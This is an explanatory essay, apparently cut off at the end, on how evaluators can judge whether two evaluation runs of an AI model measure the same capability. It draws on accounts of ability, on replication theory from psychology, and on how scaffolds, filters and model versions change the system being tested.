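# How to decide whether two evaluation runs of an AI model test the same capability

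## What is being compared when a model is tested twice

AI evaluation means giving an AI system a set of tasks and scoring the results to find out what the system can do. Developers evaluate their models before release, and governments have set up institutes to do the same. Evaluators often test a model that someone else has already tested, perhaps to check a published figure or to see whether an update has changed anything. The two results are worth comparing only if both tests measured the same capability, and evaluators have no settled procedure for deciding whether they did. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

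In an invented example, two teams run a 500-question mathematics test on what they take to be the same language model. The first team reports 70% and the second 66%, or 350 correct answers against 330. The runs may disagree on many more than 20 questions, since the model could have answered 60 questions correctly only in the first run and 40 only in the second.

The gap could have several causes. The company that serves the model may have changed it between the two dates. One run may have gone wrong, for instance because the testing software cut off long answers before the last line. Scores also vary slightly by chance, which may account for some of the four points. Or the two teams may have tested different things despite using the same questions, in which case both scores may be right. The teams could have tested different things even if both had reported 70%, because two quite different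 tests can produce the same score.

### The parts of an evaluation run

An *item* is a single question in the test, such as "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", stored with its correct answer, 24. The team running the test puts the item in a *prompt*, the full text that the model receives, which might also include an instruction to put the final answer on the last line. An *evaluation harness*, the software that runs the test, sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. The harness also applies settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

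Some teams add a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. If the scaffold runs code, the model could find the divisors of 360 by trying every number up to 360, which takes less mathematics than finding them without code. A *scoring rule* then turns the reply into a mark. A rule that requires the digits 24 will fail a model that writes "twenty-four". The *score* is usually the average of these marks over the items.

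An evaluation run is one dated execution of a test on one system, with all of these parts in place. The two teams could have differed on any of them without noticing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, lists some of the less obvious differences. Replies can vary even at temperature zero because of how a provider batches requests. Two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. And if a team allows five attempts at each item and counts any success, its score measures something different from an average over the five.

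### Particular runs and types of run

The first team's run happened once and can't be repeated. Strictly, then, no two runs are the same, so anyone who asks whether two runs were "the same" must be asking whether they were of the same type. The distinction between types and their particular instances, or tokens, comes from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. Liebesman illustrates it in *Types and Tokens* with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" One can correctly count four words in the note, by counting every inscription, or two, by counting only the different words.

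A run belongs to many types at once. Both mathematics runs are tests of a language model and both have 500 items, but perhaps only one is a test of mathematics without a calculator. The question "Was it the same test?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies in what respect the tests should be the same. Ordinary counting also depends on what is being counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives the example of an airline that carries one person twice and may count two passengers. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that identity is always relative to a kind of thing, while the standard view is that identity is absolute. Evaluators don't need to settle this dispute, because two runs are two events on either view. They need to determine whether both runs test the same capability, since that is the type the comparison depends on.

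### What a capability is

A capability is what a model can reliably do under suitable conditions, which may differ from what it did on one occasion. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying capacity *competence* and its expression on an occasion *performance*. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* illustrates the difference with Kevin, an imaginary expert who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording.

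For a language model, the equivalent of the lighting is the prompt, the settings and much else around the model. Harding and Sharadin call these the background conditions. (Where the model stops and the conditions begin is partly a matter of convention.) Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write the idea as a sum:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

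Here φᵢ is the observed result on item *i*, and θᵢ is the model's underlying capability on that item. The next three terms are systematic shifts: s(xᵢ) comes from the phrasing of the item, r(h) from settings such as temperature, and g(c) from the surrounding context, such as standing instructions to the model. The dots stand for other influences, and εᵢ is random error. If the model has not changed, θᵢ cancels when the second team's sum is subtracted from the first's, so the four-point drop must come from the remaining terms. Classical theories of human testing treat everything apart from ability as random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for AI systems, because a change of phrasing or settings can shift results systematically in one direction.

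The equation assumes that there is a capability for θᵢ to represent. On the simpler account of what a capability is, which Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X. They think most people in machine learning work with this idea. One advantage is that a single lucky answer or bad prompt doesn't decide whether a model has a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a related view, treating capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items.

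But reliable success can come from something other than the capability being tested. Suppose the forgeries Kevin sees all happen to be in worse condition than the real vases, and he is simply sorting the shabby from the well kept. He scores perfectly without using any ability to detect forgeries. Language models do this too. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. It relied largely on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its results fell when researchers wrote items on which those rules gave the wrong answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a model that classified film reviews reliably, but researchers who examined its internal workings found that actors' names were influencing its classifications.

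Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their *conditional analysis*, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A model "tries" to do X, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They do not claim that models have intentions. To test whether a model is "trying", they propose varying the input and checking that the output changes only when the variation matters to X. If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that passes this test but gets its sums wrong has "tried" and failed.

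Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards outputs that were not attempts and judges the model on the rest. Suppose that 30 of the second team's 500 replies were refusals, all using the same stock sentence regardless of the numbers in the question. The model got 330 of the other 470 right, or 70.2%, so the gap disappears if the first run had no refusals. However, a team could use this procedure to explain away failures by declaring that the model was not trying. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to decide in advance how they will test whether the model is trying, and they warn that the evidence weakens as the number of attempts shrinks. The 470 remaining questions might also be easier than the 30 the model refused.

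Philosophers have found counterexamples to conditional accounts of ability for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) includes one from Keith Lehrer, about a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she cannot bring herself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say she is able to. A comparable AI model would be one trained to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to try. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem. They point to an amendment that requires some action that would bring about X to be practically available to the model, and they suggest interpreting availability as the probability of the action. Another counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt, though the word "reliably" seems to resolve this case.

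The test for trying also has gaps. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there are almost no changes under which the output should stay the same. A test of behaviour also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all circumstances. Still, comparing two evaluation runs requires only a way to tell success at the task from success by coincidence, which the orthodox analysis does not supply, rather than a complete theory of ability. Other writers have used the account. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts its distinction between competence and performance, and *Just aware enough* (2026) applies its definition to tests of awareness in artificial systems.

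Nobody can test an ability in the abstract, so an evaluator also has to decide what will count as exercising it. Harding and Sharadin call this decision an *operationalisation construct*. It generates the questions and defines what counts as success on each one. For Kevin, the construct might be a particular selection of vases and a rule for marking his verdicts, or a request to list the features that give a forgery away. A benchmark is one construct fixed as a dataset and a scoring metric, so two benchmarks can have the same label but use different constructs. *BenchBrowser* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that supposedly test the same capability, which may rank models differently on it.

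### Why identical items do not settle the matter

Using the same items in two runs is neither enough nor necessary to ensure that they test the same capability, as two small cases show.

The first example is adapted from Harding and Sharadin. Two runs both contain the item "What is 23 + 34?" In one run the question stands alone. In the other, the prompt opens with the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57." The model replies 57 and is marked correct both times, but the first run tested addition and the second tested whether the model follows instructions. Changing 23 to 24 in the second run would confirm this, because the model would still answer 57. No evaluator would write that prompt by accident. A more realistic way for identical items to stop testing the same capability is contamination, where the questions or their answers are in the model's training data.

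For the second case, consider the capability of adding two positive two-digit integers. There are 90 such integers, which make 8,100 ordered pairs. One team could draw 500 pairs at random, and another could draw 500 from the rest. The two tests would share no questions, but both would test two-digit addition, because a rule for producing pairs, rather than any particular list of them, defines this capability.

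Addition is unusual, though, in having a rule that generates every possible question. Nobody has such a rule for "mathematical reasoning", so a team that writes 500 new problems may unintentionally test a different mix of skills. Harding and Sharadin say one advantage of benchmarks is that researchers who reuse the same dataset need not worry that they have changed the construct. Reusing the items is a sensible precaution, but researchers still have to judge whether the two runs test the same capability.

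### Three families of criteria

The criteria that evaluators can use for that judgement fall into three families, according to what they compare.

*Purpose* criteria compare what the two runs were meant to find out. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both models ran inside identical software, the scores compare the models under that setup. If engineers built a specially tuned agent around each model, the scores compare the complete systems, and the higher-scoring system may not contain the better model. Purpose criteria also cover whether a test can serve its intended purpose. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) sets out a procedure in which evaluators state their claim about a capability before testing, then check whether the test can distinguish that capability from other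 ways of getting a high score.

*Item-structure* criteria compare the questions by subject matter, format and difficulty, and by the pattern of results across many models. If models that do well on one set of questions tend to do badly on another, the two sets probably don't measure the same capability.

*Reproducibility* criteria compare the results themselves. They cover whether running the test again would give the same score and, if not, how much the score would change. This is largely a statistical question. In its report AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with a method that can show how much of the variation in results comes from each source.

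The families can lead to different conclusions. A model instructed to output 57 will do so every time on the same item, so that run does very well on reproducibility and item structure but is useless as a test of addition. The two sets of 500 number pairs have no items in common, yet they serve the same purpose well. Which differences between runs matter depends on what the evaluators wanted to learn, so a comparison of the two mathematics scores should begin with what the first team was trying to find out when it got its 70%.

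## Establishing what the first run was meant to measure

Psychologists have long argued about when one experiment counts as a repeat of another. The argument intensified after 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated a set of published psychology studies. More than 60% of the studies failed to *replicate*, meaning that the second attempt did not produce the original result. Other psychologists objected that many of the second attempts had strayed from the original methods and so were poor evidence against the originals. The first mathematics team could raise the same objection if the second team announced that the 70% was wrong. To answer it, the second team would have to know which parts of the first run it needed to preserve.

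### What makes one experiment a repeat of another

The psychologist Stefan Schmidt's 2009 article *Shall We Really Do It Again?* describes the different functions of replication. Researchers may repeat an experiment to find out whether chance, a faulty procedure or fraud produced the result, whether the result holds for other people, or whether the hypothesis holds up under a different kind of test. In his account, a replication re-establishes the original's "primary information focus", the part of the procedure that carries the information the experiment is about, such as the instructions and materials that participants receive. Everything else is background, and how much of it should change depends on the replication's function.

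One of Schmidt's examples is a study in which people timed rats running through a maze. The organisers told them that some rats were "maze bright" and others "maze dull". The rats did not differ, but people recorded faster runs for the supposedly bright ones. A *direct* replication would repeat the study as closely as possible. A *conceptual* replication would use another method to test the same idea, that expectations distort observation. For instance, people could record the heart rates of volunteers who they wrongly believe have taken caffeine.

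In the mathematics test, the focus is presumably the problems and the instruction to solve them, while the server that ran the model is background. The line "You may use a calculator" is harder to classify because it depends on what the first team wanted to know, which the problems don't show.

Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, proposes a more exact criterion, which he calls the resampling account. To specify the respect in which two experiments must be the same, Machery divides an experiment into four components, each of which an experimenter could change while leaving the others alone. The *units* are the people or things under study, and the *treatments* are what the experimenter does to them. The *measurements* record the outcome, and the *setting* covers the circumstances in which all this happens. (The psychologist Lee Cronbach had used a similar division in 1982. In that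 version, as the online chapter *What is a replication* explains, the units come from a real or hypothetical population to which the conclusions should apply.)

Each component is either a random factor or a fixed factor. Machery's main example is a 1995 experiment in which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage asked 60 people to solve 15 short probability problems, or vignettes, each written in four formats. People did much better when the numbers appeared as frequencies, such as "8 out of every 10". The 60 people are a *random factor* because they stand in for people in general, and another 60 could have taken their place. Machery also treats the 15 problems as a random factor, since they stand in for all the similar problems that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could have written. A *fixed factor* is a component about which the experimenter claims nothing beyond the values she used.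 Researchers who test a new drug usually make no claim about other drugs, so the drug is fixed.

Machery defines a replication as an experiment that draws new samples of the original's random factors from the same populations. An *extension* changes a fixed factor or samples from a different population. If Gigerenzer and Hoffrage meant their claim to cover adults, testing another 60 adults would be a replication and testing 60 children would be an extension. A replication tests the *reliability* of the original experiment, meaning whether the same result would usually come up again. An extension tests its *validity*, meaning whether the result supports the researchers' conclusion. It also tests how widely the phenomenon holds.

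### An evaluation run in Machery's terms

Machery's examples come from psychology. The AI columns in the table below adapt his scheme and are not part of his account.

| Component | Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment | An AI evaluation run | Usual status in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 60 participants | The model, with any scaffold that the claim covers | Fixed, because the claim is about this system |
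| Treatments | 15 probability problems in four formats | The items | Fixed or random, and teams often do not say which |
| Measurements | The marking of each answer | The scoring rule | Fixed |
| Setting | The place and occasion of the test | The infrastructure: harness, temperature and other settings, the provider's hardware | Fixed where the team controls it, otherwise unknown |

The first row differs most from ordinary psychology, where participants are nearly always treated as a random factor. An AI evaluation usually concerns one model, so it has a sample of one. A closer parallel is the decades of research on H.M., a patient who had memory loss after brain surgery. A memory test on another patient would not have repeated a test on H.M. Similarly, a run on an updated model is an extension even if every other detail matches, unless the first team meant its claim to cover later versions.

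Testing the single model still involves some sampling, since each reply is one draw from the replies the model could have given. Running the same 500 items again draws 500 new replies.

Some parts of a run fit more than one row. For example, the instruction "Show your working" is in the same text as the item, so it could count as treatment or as setting. When comparing two runs, which row it goes in matters less than whether the first team's claim covers other wordings of the instruction or only that one.

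### Fixed and random items in the mathematics test

Suppose the 500 questions are a professional examination with a pass mark of 65%, and the first team wanted to know whether the model would pass. Then the questions are fixed. The second run used the same questions, so it's a replication, and the four-point gap must come from the model's replies, the system or the procedure. If the second team had written 500 new questions, its run would have been an extension, and a score of 66% would not have contradicted the first team's result.

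Suppose the first team wanted to know how well the model solves secondary-school competition problems, and chose these 500 as a sample. The items are then random, and a team that wrote 500 new problems of the same kind would be replicating the first run. A score of 66% on the new problems would be direct evidence about the first team's claim, although part of the gap could come from the new problems being slightly harder. The actual second run collected new replies to the same questions. Even a score of exactly 70% would have given no evidence that a different 500 problems would produce about the same score.

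So the same pair of runs can be a full replication or only a partial check, depending on a decision the first team may never have written down. Teams also get the decision wrong by making one choice in their statistics and another in their prose. Yarkoni argues in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that psychologists routinely overlook the limits their statistical models place on generalisation, then make sweeping verbal claims with no meaningful connection to the numbers. An evaluation team would make the same mistake if it calculated its margin of error as though only these 500 questions mattered and then announced that the model "solves 70% of competition problems".

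Intentions cannot make up for a very small test, either. A team that gives an AI agent four long tasks may want to draw conclusions about long tasks in general, but four are too few to treat as a random sample in a statistical model. In the extreme case, which the psychologists Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl described in 1999, a study uses a single example to represent a category, and an apparent effect of the category may come from a peculiarity of that example.

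### Writing down a population of items

Nobody has a list of all possible probability problems from which to draw 15 at random. Machery accepts that such a population is vague but replies that populations of participants are vague too. A study of 60 students might be about students, adults, or everyone, and the researchers may not have decided which. He proposes making a population of vignettes more definite with a recipe for generating more of them, which another researcher could follow.

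To follow a recipe for Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's problems, a writer might first choose a condition and an imperfect sign of it, such as a disease and a medical test. The writer then states how common the disease is, how often the test is positive in people who have it and how often it is positive in people who don't, and asks how likely someone with a positive test is to have the disease. Anyone could write a hundred problems this way with different subjects and numbers.

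A test of competition mathematics needs a longer specification. The first team might specify that every problem has a single whole number as its answer and requires nothing beyond the secondary-school syllabus. The problems are split equally among algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. An experienced competitor should need 5 to 20 minutes to solve each one, and two people must solve it independently before it goes into the test. The writers search the web for each finished problem and discard it if they find a close match.

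A second team could then produce 500 problems without seeing the originals. To test the recipe itself, two groups of writers could follow it separately. If the same model scored 70% on one group's problems and 50% on the other's in the same week, the recipe would be missing something that affects difficulty.

### Objections to the resampling account

An evaluator can define a type of run as broadly or as narrowly as she likes. Almost any two evaluations count as "tests of a language model", but no team will ever repeat a run if the type includes the batch in which the provider's computers processed each request. On Machery's account, the original claim determines the right breadth, because the fixed and random factors record what the claim covers. Whether two runs are the same then depends on the first team's intentions, which the team may not have disclosed. Machery answers that experimenters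 can declare their intentions in advance by stating which populations they are sampling. In psychology, Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay made a related proposal in 2017 that every empirical paper should state the constraints on its generality.

Even a declared population can be imprecise. Suppose the second team's writers went to school in a country that teaches more geometry. Their problems follow the recipe but differ slightly from the first team's, so the two sets arguably come from different populations and the second run is an extension. Every repeat will differ from its original in some such way, and if every difference makes the repeat an extension, there are no replications. In practice, an evaluator will ignore differences she has no reason to think matter. This is reasonable, but she has to judge which differences are relevant herself, because Machery's definitions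 don't specify them.

Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, make three objections to the account. They argue that its treatment of the functions and types of replication is not substantially different from the existing functional account. If so, the choice between the two accounts matters little to evaluators, since both lead to the same practice.

Their second objection, which matters more in practice, is that the account is too restrictive about what researchers can generalise from a replication and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalisation. A chemist who measures the melting point of one piece of pure copper can generalise to other pieces without having drawn hers at random, because she knows that the melting point of pure copper varies very little. Benchmark items are seldom drawn at random, so if random sampling were the only basis for generalising,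 hardly any benchmark score would support conclusions about questions outside the benchmark. Calling the items a random factor is therefore best understood as stating the team's claim, which needs separate support, such as knowledge of how the writers produced the items and how much the model's results vary between them.

The third objection is that Machery's way of ending the dispute over direct and conceptual replication hides a deeper disagreement about values and how to distribute research resources. Evaluators face a similar choice when they have money for only one more run and can either check the 70% result or test whether the model does as well on university mathematics. Calling the first a replication and the second an extension does not settle which one to fund.

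Machery considers the notion of conceptual replication confused. The usual classification calls a study conceptual if it changes the treatments or measurements and direct if it changes only the participants, and it has no name for a change of setting. He sees no principle behind this, since new vignettes and new participants can both be fresh samples. Matarese (2022) replies in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication* that there are deep-rooted reasons for the distinction and that Machery has offered only a misleading "semantic shift". The caffeine study changes both the treatment and the measurement of the rat study, so Machery would have to call it an extension. That term leaves out the fact that both studies test whether expectations distort observation. Evaluators also want to say that a test with written proofs and a test with numerical answers both test mathematical reasoning.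 They can say so and still record that the second run extends the first, but it is hard to know whether both tests do measure mathematical reasoning.

### Why repeating a test does not show what it measures

Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, doubts that psychologists usually know this. She argues that every attempt to repeat an experiment involves *individuation judgements* about which features make it the same experiment. A researcher who repeats a study without recording the temperature of the laboratory has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that temperature is irrelevant. Even direct replication, on a standard definition, involves such judgements. The editorial *Registered Reports* defines it as an attempt to duplicate the conditions that existing theory and evidence treat as necessary for the effect, so the researcher needs a theory before she can copy the procedure.

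Feest's main example is the "Mozart effect", the supposed improvement in people's intelligence after they listen to Mozart. Suppose an experimenter plays children a fast Mozart piece in a major key, and they do better on an intelligence test. The piece could have helped because Mozart wrote it, because it was fast or because it was in a major key. How she describes the piece affects how she designs the experiment. She may check whether the children already know Mozart's music if she thinks the composer matters, or check their mood if she thinks the key matters. Feest calls this the problem of *conceptual scope*. It also applies to the outcome, since the test might measure intelligence in general or something much narrower.

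Playing the same piece to more children cannot separate the effects of the composer, the speed and the key, because every repetition combines all three. Feest concludes that direct replication may show that an effect exists but "cannot say what kind of effect". Researchers could avoid this difficulty by claiming only that this recording, played in this way, raises scores on this test, but they rarely set out to establish such a narrow claim.

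A conceptual replication might use another piece by Mozart or another test of spatial reasoning. This appears to do better, but Feest objects that anyone who compares the two results must already assume that both experiments concern the same effect, which is the point in question. If the results differ, the second experiment may not have detected the effect, or it may have tested for a different one.

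The history of the research supports Feest. Rauscher and two colleagues reported the Mozart effect in 1993. They had played people the Sonata for Two Pianos in D major and given them a spatial reasoning task from the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Other researchers looked for the effect with different tests and did not find it. Rauscher then conceded that it was confined to the kind of spatial reasoning that the Stanford-Binet task measures. Another critic, Christopher Chabris, suggested in 1999 that the sonata worked because it was cheerful and put listeners in a good mood. Psychologists now regard the effect as largely debunked, but Feest argues that much of their dispute was about what the effect was supposed to be, and only part of it was about whether Rauscher had found one.

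### A benchmark called "reasoning"

A benchmark labelled "reasoning" might consist of short stories about shopping or travel, each ending in a question that takes four steps of arithmetic to answer. If a model scores 80%, it may have succeeded because it can plan a sequence of steps, because it is good at picking facts out of a story, or because the items resemble thousands of textbook exercises in its training data. Scoring 80% on each of ten more runs would show that the score is reliable, but all three explanations would still be possible.

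A team might try a second "reasoning" benchmark, made of logic puzzles without numbers, and find that the model scores 45%. The model may reason less well than the first score suggested, or one of the benchmarks may not measure reasoning. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The philosopher Eran Tal makes a related argument about measurement in general. Defenders of the first benchmark can always blame the change of method, and *Registered Reports* gives this as a reason why failed conceptual replications rarely lead researchers to question the phenomenon. Even if the model had scored 80% on the puzzles too, the agreement might have been a coincidence.

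Feest recommends that researchers test specific suspicions about what else could have produced a result. For the story benchmark, a team could double the length of each story with irrelevant sentences and leave the four steps of arithmetic unchanged. If the score fell from 80% to 50%, the ability to pick out the relevant facts would account for a good part of the original result. The team could then mark the relevant sentences in bold to see whether the score recovered. Experiments like these narrow down what the benchmark measures, but they don't prove that "reasoning" is the right word for it.

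Feest's charge that conceptual replication assumes what it should show is less convincing when researchers state their assumption in advance. Before running the logic puzzles, a team could predict that models that score high on the stories will also score high on the puzzles. The prediction assumes that both benchmarks measure reasoning, but it may turn out to be false, so the argument isn't circular. Feest allows in a footnote that a high correlation between two experiments might indicate that they concern the same concept, but adds that researchers can only judge this afterwards, not assume it at the start. She is right, but recording the prediction makes it harder for researchers to adjust their later judgement to fit the results.

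Feest's own method also needs direct replication. The drop from 80% to 50% means something only if the model would have scored about 80% again on the unaltered stories. She objects that repeating an experiment closely tells researchers little about their subject, though she does not deny that it can be useful, particularly for exposing sloppy statistics.

The problem of conceptual scope matters less when nothing relevant has changed between two evaluation runs. If the second team repeats the first team's procedure on the same system, both scores measure the same thing, whatever it is called. The team can report that the score on the story benchmark dropped by four points without knowing whether the benchmark measures reasoning. But if the procedure changes, someone has to judge whether the change affected the feature that mattered. The team also needs to know whether the benchmark measures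 reasoning if it wants to report that the model's *reasoning* has declined, which is a much larger claim than a four-point drop on one test.

### What to write down before a run

A good way to begin a written declaration is to state how large a claim the run was meant to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions that someone might draw from a model's success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One is that the model can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, and the other is that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second requires a much larger inference from the same evidence.

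They suggest that an evaluator settle three questions before judging whether the evidence is good enough. The first is whether the claim concerns a *criterion*, which she can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or a *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning, which she can't. The second is whether the claim is about the property she measured or a different one. If it is about a different one, the third question is whether the inference goes straight from one property to the other or passes through a construct. For example, someone might argue that olympiad success shows mathematical reasoning, which in turn makes success with the textbook likely. A score that doesn't support a claim about reasoning may still support a narrower claim.

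Devezer and Buzbas, in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* (2025), give a formal account of what a later team would need. They write an idealised experiment as an ordered list:

ξ := (K, S_pre, M, S_post, D)

K is the background knowledge behind the experiment, including its theoretical assumptions. S_pre covers the procedures up to the collection of data, M is the probability model that the researchers assume, S_post is their statistical analysis, and D is the data. An exact replication is then

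ξ′ := (K′, S_pre, M, S_post, D′)

with new data D′ and with background knowledge K′ that contains everything in K together with the details of the original experiment. In the mathematics test, S_pre includes the prompts and the harness, D consists of the marked replies, and the choice between fixed and random items belongs in M. The structure of the data must also match, including the sample size. A team that discards 30 refusals and averages over 470 items has therefore not exactly repeated a run that averaged over 500.

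K is the hardest part to pass on because it includes what the first team understood by "mathematics" and what it assumed was irrelevant, and researchers may be unaware of some of their own assumptions. Devezer and Buzbas believe that most reported experiments are not "replication-ready" and doubt that repeating such experiments can show whether the original claims are true. They acknowledge that exact replication is often impossible in practice, so their standard is too strict for everyday evaluation. It still works as a checklist, because the second team will have to guess any entry the first team leaves blank.

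For the mathematics test, the declaration could be a paragraph long:

> The system tested is one model, identified by its version number and run without tools. The team wants to estimate how often it solves secondary-school competition problems. The 500 items are a sample from the population defined in the attached recipe. The prompt and the scoring rule are fixed, and the team makes no claim about other wordings or rules. The team assumes that item order and the provider's hardware do not affect the score. "Mathematical reasoning" is only a label for success on problems of this kind. The team will count a later score within three points of this one as agreement.

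The last sentence is easy to forget. Devezer and Buzbas point out that how often a result is reproduced depends partly on the rule for deciding whether it has been. By the three-point rule, 66% does not agree with 70%. If the team had only wanted to know whether the model would reach a pass mark of 65%, the two runs would agree, because both scores pass. The three-point margin is arbitrary. A real team should base its margin on how much scores vary between runs, and choose it before anyone sees the second score, since afterwards the team will be tempted to pick whichever rule gives the more interesting answer.

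### When the first team wrote nothing

Many teams publish little more than a score, so the second team can ask the first what it meant to measure, preferably before sharing the new result. If nobody replies, the published report usually contains some clues. A table that ranks ten models on the same 500 questions suggests that the questions are fixed. They are more likely to be a sample if the summary mentions "competition mathematics", if the margin of error allows for the choice of questions, or if the team describes at length how it chose them. There would be little reason to describe the selection if only these 500 questions mattered.

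If the clues conflict, the second team should work out before running the test what its run would show under each interpretation. With enough money, it could run both the original questions and a new set and report the two scores separately.

The second team can also set its own purpose by choosing a type of run, such as tests of competition mathematics without a calculator, and checking whether both runs are of that type. To do this, it needs records of what the first team did, but it doesn't need to know what the first team intended. However, it can then say only that two runs of the type it chose gave 70% and 66%, not that it has confirmed or refuted the first team's claim.

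If the records aren't detailed enough even for that, the safest description is the narrowest one, that a particular model scored 70% on these 500 questions on a particular date. It still has to identify the model, and a product name may not be enough.

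## Checking that the same system was tested

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted. A biology test on Fable 5 would therefore mostly test Opus 4.8, whereas a mathematics test on Fable 5 and another on Mythos 5 would probably test the same model twice.

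In *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic advises developers who use Fable 5 through its API to plan for refusals, and offers ways to retry a refused request on another Claude model. Two teams could therefore send the same item to Fable 5, and one might record a refusal while the other records an answer from Opus 4.8. Before comparing scores, an evaluator has to decide what counts as the model and check whether both runs used it.

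### Where the model stops

At the core of a language model is a mathematical function:

p_θ : (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) → (z₁, z₂, …, z_V)

The inputs x₁ to xₙ are *tokens*, the words or pieces of words in the text so far. The function returns one score for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. θ stands for the *parameters*, the numbers set during training, and the *architecture* is the arrangement of calculations that uses them. The function needs other software to read and write text. That software cuts the prompt into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and picks each new token.

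Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture alone. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the tokenizer, the content filters and any scaffold. Hardware is also a background condition, since people rarely make claims about what a model can do on particular chips. Harding and Sharadin defend this choice by pointing out that researchers vary all these things while still talking about one model.

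They also propose a general rule, the *fixed-point* perspective, which treats a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations of that model. If everyone tested a model through a website with the same hidden instructions, those instructions would count as part of the model. The instructions would become a background condition once some evaluators could change them.

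The rule works poorly for agents. Suppose a team evaluates a coding agent five times with a scaffold that lets the model read files and run tests. For the sixth evaluation, the team adds another copy of the model to review every change. Under the rule, the scaffold counts as part of the model after five evaluations but not after the sixth. The earlier scores would then belong to a different model, although nothing about those runs has changed. Harding and Sharadin add that especially complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many model calls together, seems to create a new model. They present this as a consequence of their rule, but the rule seems to imply the opposite when a scaffold varies between runs.

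The rule works better if "all evaluations" means all the evaluations that a particular claim covers. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how the model and scaffold perform together, so the scaffold is a fixed factor and the sixth evaluation tested a different system. A researcher who makes a claim about the model itself expects that claim to hold under other scaffolds too, so for her the six evaluations tested one model under two conditions.

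Treating everything outside the function as a condition can also be a mistake. A scaffold could pass each mathematics question to an algebra program and return whatever the program produced. The model would reliably succeed, and it would pass Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, because its output would change with the numbers and not with the phrasing. But the algebra program would be doing the mathematics. It helps to ask what did the tested part of the work. A change *elicits* a capability, or draws it out, if the model still does that part and only gets a better chance to do it. If something else takes over some of that work, or if the parameters change, the result is a different system.

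### Versions, instructions, filters and tools

By this standard, retraining a model produces a different system, even if the update is small and the provider keeps the name, but moving the same parameters to new chips does not. *Quantisation*, which means storing the parameters less precisely to save money, falls between these cases. It changes the function slightly, and whether the change matters has to be tested.

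A *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before the user's text, usually only elicits abilities the model already has. If it tells the model to check each answer, for example, the model still has to do the mathematics. A system prompt that contained the formulas needed for the test would supply part of the solution.

Content filters can hide a capability without removing it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together can't produce such outputs, but the model keeps its general ability, which the filter "masks". A filter that sends the question to another model, as Fable 5's does, changes the system being tested on those items.

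Whether a tool changes the system being tested depends on the claim. If the claim is about unaided mathematics, a run in which code finds the divisors of 360 tests a different system from a run without code. But adding a tool that only opens the file containing the question doesn't change the system.

### How far a scaffold moves the score

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that agents try to fix. For models submitted with two or more scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. The largest gap was 29.8 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fixed between 168 and 317 problems across nine scaffolds. Repeat submissions of the same model in nominally the same scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

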